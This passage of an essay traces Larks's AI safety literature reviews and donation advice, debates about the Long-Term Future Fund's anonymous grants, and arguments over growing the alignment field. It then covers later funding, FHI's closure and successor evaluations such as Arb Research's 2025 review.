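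Even so, Larks found it "a bit concerning" that anonymity stopped donors from checking the fund managers' work, and he would have worried more if the managers had given fewer details. The grant was about 3% of the year's total, so a mistake would have wasted little money. The larger risk was that anonymous grants would become common. Donors who know a recipient's name can look up the person's papers, ask colleagues and notice if the person is a manager's friend. Without a name, they have to trust the managers and anyone the managers consult, much as MIRI's donors had to trust its staff.

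Donors could not fully oversee named grants either. The reports explained why the managers had made a grant but rarely what came of it. Recipients told CEA how they had spent the money. Gleave said that evaluating every small grant in detail was not worth it.

### How the fund and its reporting changed

In 2021 the fund began letting any grantee opt out of public reporting. Bergal, by then the fund's chair, announced this in an EA Forum post called *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. The change removed a reason not to apply, but it made the reports less useful as a sample of the fund's work. If awkward or unusual grants are the most likely to go unreported, the reports will make the fund's grants look safer to donors than they are.

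In the question session, Jonas Vollmer, the head of EA Funds, had suggested a second, more "mainstream" fund that would support most of the established institutes working on the long-term future. This might have satisfied both Larks and the donors who preferred familiar institutions. Donors to the new fund could recognise the recipients, so they would not need to trust the managers as much. The LTFF could then have concentrated on risky small projects, and its donors would no longer have paid Larks's tax.

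One participant liked the idea but worried that Open Philanthropy, which already supported many of these institutes, might respond to the new fund by giving them less. Donors would then think they were helping a particular institute when they were freeing Open Philanthropy's money for something else. Another participant replied that the fund could tell donors this, which would be honest but would also remove much of the reason to give.

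Gleave suggested a similar split and thought that explaining grants clearly had benefits, since accountability usually makes organisations work better. Habryka thought that pressure to make lower-risk grants had greatly reduced the good the fund could expect to do. But according to Gleave, the fund received about twice as many complaints about taking too much risk as about taking too little. Larks belonged to neither group. He wanted the managers to make unusual grants and explain them publicly, which is difficult when some recipients want privacy.

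Meanwhile, the fund grew quickly. Between November 2020 and its May 2021 report, it made 27 grants worth $1.65 million, more money than it granted in all of 2020, and it expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million in 2021. By 2023 it was making about 250 grants a year, up from 35 in 2020. It had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff, which is roughly a day and a half of work per grant, including time spent on rejected applications.

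Public reports became less frequent as the fund grew. Bergal's are dated May, July and December 2021, and then April 2023. In August 2023 she discussed the fund's growth and openness in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. She thought the fund should go back to taking applications in rounds if it couldn't soon hire more full-time staff, especially a full-time chair. At the end of that month, Linch, calebp and colleagues (2023) invited new questions in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* and said it could be an unusually good time to donate. Nine people signed the post, compared with the five who ran the fund in 2020.

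*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* later repeated the argument Habryka had made in the question session, that other funders make only large grants, keep to established subjects, avoid controversy or accept applications only at certain times. Larks also valued the fund because it could make small grants. The post estimates that filling these gaps would take well over $1 million a year, but it leaves open how much good each extra dollar would do.

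### Larks's decision to give again

In his coded conclusion, Larks said he would donate to the LTFF again. He found small projects very attractive to fund and knew of no other practical way for small donors to reach them. This reason holds even if the tax is real, because when a third of a gift goes to large organisations, the other two thirds still reach people the donor could not have found.

Larks had two reservations about the fund. He wanted it to stop giving to organisations large enough to run their own fundraising campaigns, and he was "a little concerned" about possible staff changes when it separated from CEA. The second concern was reasonable. According to the fund, Wage and Toner were no longer on the regular team by the spring of 2021. Bergal, Gleave and Habryka remained, and the fund began trying out guest managers.

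## The debate over growing the field and whether it needed money

Larks hoped good technical work would draw new researchers into AI safety. Alex Flint thought this growth would make good work harder, and some other readers wondered whether the field still needed small donors.

### The research flywheel

Larks called his model of success the research flywheel. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attract people who want to help, who think the problems look solvable, or who can't leave a good puzzle alone (Larks called this "nerd-sniping"). Solving some of these problems gives the field credibility and prestige, which attract more people. The newcomers find and solve more problems, so the same work both makes progress and enlarges the field.

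Larks also saw some value in answering critics and in arguing for the field's importance, as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did. But he left out most writing on strategy, which discusses how AI might develop and what the field should do about it. He thought much of it added little, and suspected people already in the field would write it anyway. He made an exception for comparisons of technical approaches.

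That exception covers some important work. Larks admired an essay in which Andrew Critch, the founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), compared research areas by how useful and how neglected they were. Critch argued that agent foundations and value learning, which Larks had thought central to reducing existential risk, were not very useful. If Critch was right, the flywheel could attract people to the wrong problems for years.

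In *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Flint agreed that strategy writing rarely taught readers much. When a commenter replied that it could give a view of the whole field, Flint said that strategy writing was important but extremely difficult to do well, and that some early pieces by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had been very useful. Flint's complaint differs from Larks's. If good strategy work is rare because it is difficult, donors may have more reason to pay for it.

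Larks also asked whether technical research would happen without donors. He was less keen to fund safety work that companies would do anyway, for example on self-driving cars, and he valued research less if it also made AI more powerful. Work on superintelligent AI is less likely than work on current systems to happen without donations. But it lacks the quick feedback that work on current systems gives, so donors have to trust theories that nobody can yet test.

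### Flint's case for depth

Flint was impressed that Larks had a theory of how alignment might succeed and had stated it clearly enough to criticise, but thought the theory was "completely wrong". Flint wanted donors to fund deep technical work that really improves our understanding of how to build beneficial AI.

Flint suspected that the papers Larks had reviewed varied hugely in depth, but depth is hard to recognise. Flint found it "fearsomely difficult" to say, even years later, which research from 2012 or 2018 had moved the field forward. Flint was therefore glad that Larks had made informal judgements rather than simply counting papers.

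Flint compared a research field to a computer program or a company. Adding code to a program or staff to a company usually makes important work harder, because most people struggle to ignore the mess growing around them. Flint thought the well-known big companies were rare successes, and that even they were bad places to do important work. The field would have to grow, but Flint wanted it to grow gradually and aim for depth.

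Larks had found some evidence for this worry. Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship funds PhD students who want to work on the long-term effects of AI. In 2020 Larks skimmed the abstracts of papers by the fellows chosen in 2018. Over half of these fellows had published nothing relevant to safety in 2019 or 2020, and only one had co-written a paper that he considered highly relevant. Open Philanthropy told him that the fellowship was partly meant to build a community. Two years is a short time in a PhD, but the result suggests that a prestigious award can bring people into the field without producing much safety research.

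### The exchange with Linda

The commenter Linda thought healthy growth was easier than Flint feared. Linda said the field could grow by training people who already cared about AI safety, usually EA undergraduates, or by persuading skilled AI researchers to join. Many of the undergraduates were already trying to become safety researchers. Linda argued that ignoring them would create more noise than helping them, because academic prestige would pull them away from the real problem, and that telling them to stop would be bad for the field's culture.

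Linda worried more that skilled researchers might join because safety had become fashionable, then take over the field and change its focus. But the field needed to be respectable, and nobody knew how long it could safely wait. Linda's best plan was to bring in as many committed people as possible, which would strengthen the early members' existing influence over the field's direction.

Linda also thought comparing a field to a single company was misleading. Someone at MIRI had told Linda that he hardly read other people's work, so it made no difference to him how much noise they published. This is weak evidence, because MIRI was unusually isolated. Newcomers and donors are also less able than an experienced researcher to tell which papers to skip.

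Linda saw the pressure to publish constantly as the main obstacle to deep work in universities. Many safety researchers have since escaped some of that pressure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. MIRI published very little after 2017 and its main research directions still failed, which shows that freedom from the pressure to publish isn't enough.

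Flint replied that anyone who really wanted to help with AI safety was welcome, whatever their skill or experience. Flint's concern was that prestige could attract people with little interest in helping and tempt people already doing useful work to chase status instead. Linda answered that they were "mostly on the same page", and both supported helping individuals who wanted to contribute.

They still disagreed about prestige. Linda was unsure whether it did more harm than good, but pointed out that some people with the right motives might be too agreeable to join until the field became acceptable. In reply, Flint did not return to how easily researchers can ignore noise. Flint also objected to drawing people in through altruism, an objection that is hard to reconcile with welcoming everyone who wants to help.

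### Where Larks decided to give

In his coded conclusion, Larks wrote that more and more of the best work was happening in places where extra donations seemed unlikely to help, such as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, Google's AI company DeepMind, and OpenAI. He was pleased that DeepMind and OpenAI had productive safety teams, but small donors could do little for them. He also passed over MIRI because it disclosed too little.

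Among the groups doing first-class technical research, Larks thought CHAI could make the most credible use of more money, and he planned a significant donation. His reservations were that Rohin Shah, one of CHAI's strongest researchers, was leaving for DeepMind, and that academic groups can get distracted from their original purpose. He had criticized Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) harshly in the past, but he now thought it was more productive and focused.

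Larks expected to give to BERI as well. BERI helps university researchers with things that are awkward to arrange through a university. It employed two machine learning engineers who worked with researchers at CHAI, and in 2020 it began six trial collaborations with groups including Anca Dragan's lab at Berkeley. Larks liked this approach because university research is prestigious and connected to mainstream AI, while BERI could keep its support focused on existential risk. The approach therefore suited his flywheel, which relies on prestige to attract researchers.

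Larks's one concern was that BERI was "something of a one-man operation". He had known Critch well but knew very little about BERI's current leader, Sawyer Bernath. Donors could reserve their gifts for BERI's work with FHI, CSER or CHAI, but in 2021 Larks guessed that such restrictions made almost no difference for small donors, presumably because BERI could shift its other money to compensate.

His last choice was the LTFF, because it could reach small projects.

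### Did the field need more money?

One reader counted only four organisations out of 17 that were publicly asking for donations: BERI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk and AI Impacts. The reader concluded that AI safety did not seem very short of money, and recommended BERI as the only way to increase funding for safety researchers at top universities. The reader suggested that direct gifts to FHI, CHAI or CSER might replace money from other donors or come with limits on how the groups could spend it.

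Jonas Vollmer, the head of EA Funds, replied that the LTFF was also looking for money, and the reader corrected the comment. Someone who worked at CSER praised BERI but added that FHI, CHAI and CSER were always open to donations. The commenter from the Future of Life Institute thought it was wrong, and potentially dangerous, to believe that the field did not need money.

The details Larks collected show that an organisation may be able to use more money even when it isn't fundraising, contrary to what the reader had assumed.

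| Organisation | Fundraising position in late 2020 | Evidence on whether money was the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Accepted donations | Volunteers ran it, and hiring paid staff depended partly on donations |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Asking the public | It had about six months' money and planned to spend more in 2021 |
| CHAI | Accepted donations, but its donation page was broken | It had spent about 20% less than planned because of the pandemic |
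| Ought | Not seeking public donations | It had spent about $1.2 million of a planned $2.5 million, partly because hiring was slow |

More money would probably have helped AI Safety Camp, which was not on the reader's list of four. Ought had trouble spending the money it already had. CHAI's need is harder to judge because the pandemic had held back its spending, perhaps only temporarily. CHAI's web page was broken, so anyone giving by credit card had to telephone the university, but that isn't evidence of whether CHAI needed money.

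FHI's case shows that an organisation's silence can be misleading. Larks thought FHI was limited more by talent than by money, and it had not answered his questions about donations. After he published, FHI told him that it could not share its financial information but would still appreciate donations. A year later, he reported that Oxford had temporarily banned it from fundraising.

Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $19 million on AI in 2020, far more than most individuals could give. When it published suggestions for small donors, none concerned AI or existential risk. But it sometimes limited its support to 50% or 60% of what a charity needed, so a charity could need money even though the field's largest funder thought well of it. Larks disliked this policy because it made charities spend effort finding other donors, and good projects could go unfunded if the charities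 found none.

Flint was heartened that so much important research already had enough money, but distressed that, twenty years after MIRI's founding, the field had neither solved alignment nor found a way to turn large sums of money into a solution. Flint asked whether depth could be scaled up and, if not, why not.

Linda's comments partly answer this, because they point out that research is hard to do well without colleagues and a salary. People outside existing institutions could therefore have had something to offer, even though those institutions produced most of the good research. Larks moved in a similar direction in 2021, when he wrote that he wanted the LTFF to have enough money that skilled researchers could confidently make a career of its grants. Salaries could use a lot more money, but someone still has to pick the right people, and Flint's difficulty in recognising depth applies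 to that choice too.

### What became of the organisations and the money

Oxford closed FHI in April 2024. According to FHI, the university's philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The shortage of people that Larks noticed that year may therefore have been due more to university rules than to a lack of good candidates.

Researchers have continued to move to companies. In its 2025 review of technical AI safety, the consultancy Arb Research lists Shah and Dragan among Google DeepMind's safety researchers, along with Allan Dafoe, who had led FHI's AI governance work. CHAI and BERI had supported some of these people when donors could still help them. The review also lists several safety teams at OpenAI, but no named successor to Superalignment, the team OpenAI created in 2023 to work on controlling superintelligent AI and disbanded in 2024.

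BERI has continued under a new leader. Bernath ran it from 2019 to 2024, according to the FAR.AI profile *Sawyer Bernath*, and now works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. BERI's current executive director, who posts on the EA Forum as elizabethcooper, has advertised for a deputy who could eventually take over. The job covers what would be "five or six roles at a larger organization", including finance, legal coordination and personnel. Larks's worry about BERI's dependence on one person still seems reasonable, although BERI is planning for succession.

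Funding has since grown. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research over five months, roughly twice what Larks thought it had spent on AI in all of 2020. By 2025, funders had put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety projects.

Companies pay for much of the work too. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work, "in some sense", on iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its outputs. This is one way to spend large sums on alignment, but it may not have the depth Flint wanted. Arb Research says the approach assumes, among other things, that alignment is easier than building the relevant capabilities and that models can't easily deceive people without practice.

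### Why the reviews stopped, and what donors can use now

In the 2021 review, the last one, Larks said he had more ground to cover and less time, and was spending more of that time collecting information and less of it analysing. He advertised for a research assistant to email organisations and fill in a spreadsheet. These difficulties are close to the harm Flint had predicted growth would cause, although they affected the field's reviewer rather than its researchers.

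Larks later wrote on the EA Forum that the series had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that he was never sure how many people it helped. The reviews received many votes, but so did posts that took much less effort. Some donors told him, occasionally years later, that the reviews had influenced them, but they generally didn't say how much. His highlight was learning that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had mentioned the review. Another forum user offered to pay him for past reviews or commission new ones for 2022 and 2023.

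In the same discussion, another commenter suggested several reasons nobody had built a GiveWell for AI safety. A few large funders supplied most of the money, and people who could evaluate the field usually preferred to work for those funders or do the research themselves. Many people in the field were friends, which discouraged frank criticism, and they disagreed about basic questions that any evaluation would have to settle.

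Arb Research now covers much of what Larks covered. Its 2025 review has about 800 links, organised by research agenda, and explains how each agenda is supposed to help. Arb's staff spent only about two hours on each entry and left out policy, strategy and security. The review doesn't compare charities' budgets and reserves, so a donor can use it to find promising research but not to decide which group most needs money.

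In late 2024 one donor published a comparison of 28 organisations that was closer to what Larks had done. He favoured political advocacy over research, and his top five included MIRI and PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. He would have funded CHAI only if he had a lot more money, and even then might have given to other causes first. He relied on public information and, unlike Larks, did not show drafts to the organisations. MIRI then corrected his claim that it did not aim its work at policymakers, and other readers objected that much policy work has to stay private.

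The writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a broader guide to non-profits in late 2025. He knew many of the groups from evaluating applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the guide is less useful for finding organisations that had not applied there.

At a conference in 2025, participants spent an hour discussing how a GiveWell for AI safety might measure success, for example by counting citations. The head of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, attended and thought it outrageous that amateurs were still debating this after funders had spent so much. He wanted the large funders to publish scoring criteria, as many traditional foundations do, so that applicants would know what they had to achieve. Written criteria would make funders' decisions easier to challenge, but the funders would first have to agree on what counts as progress in AI safety.
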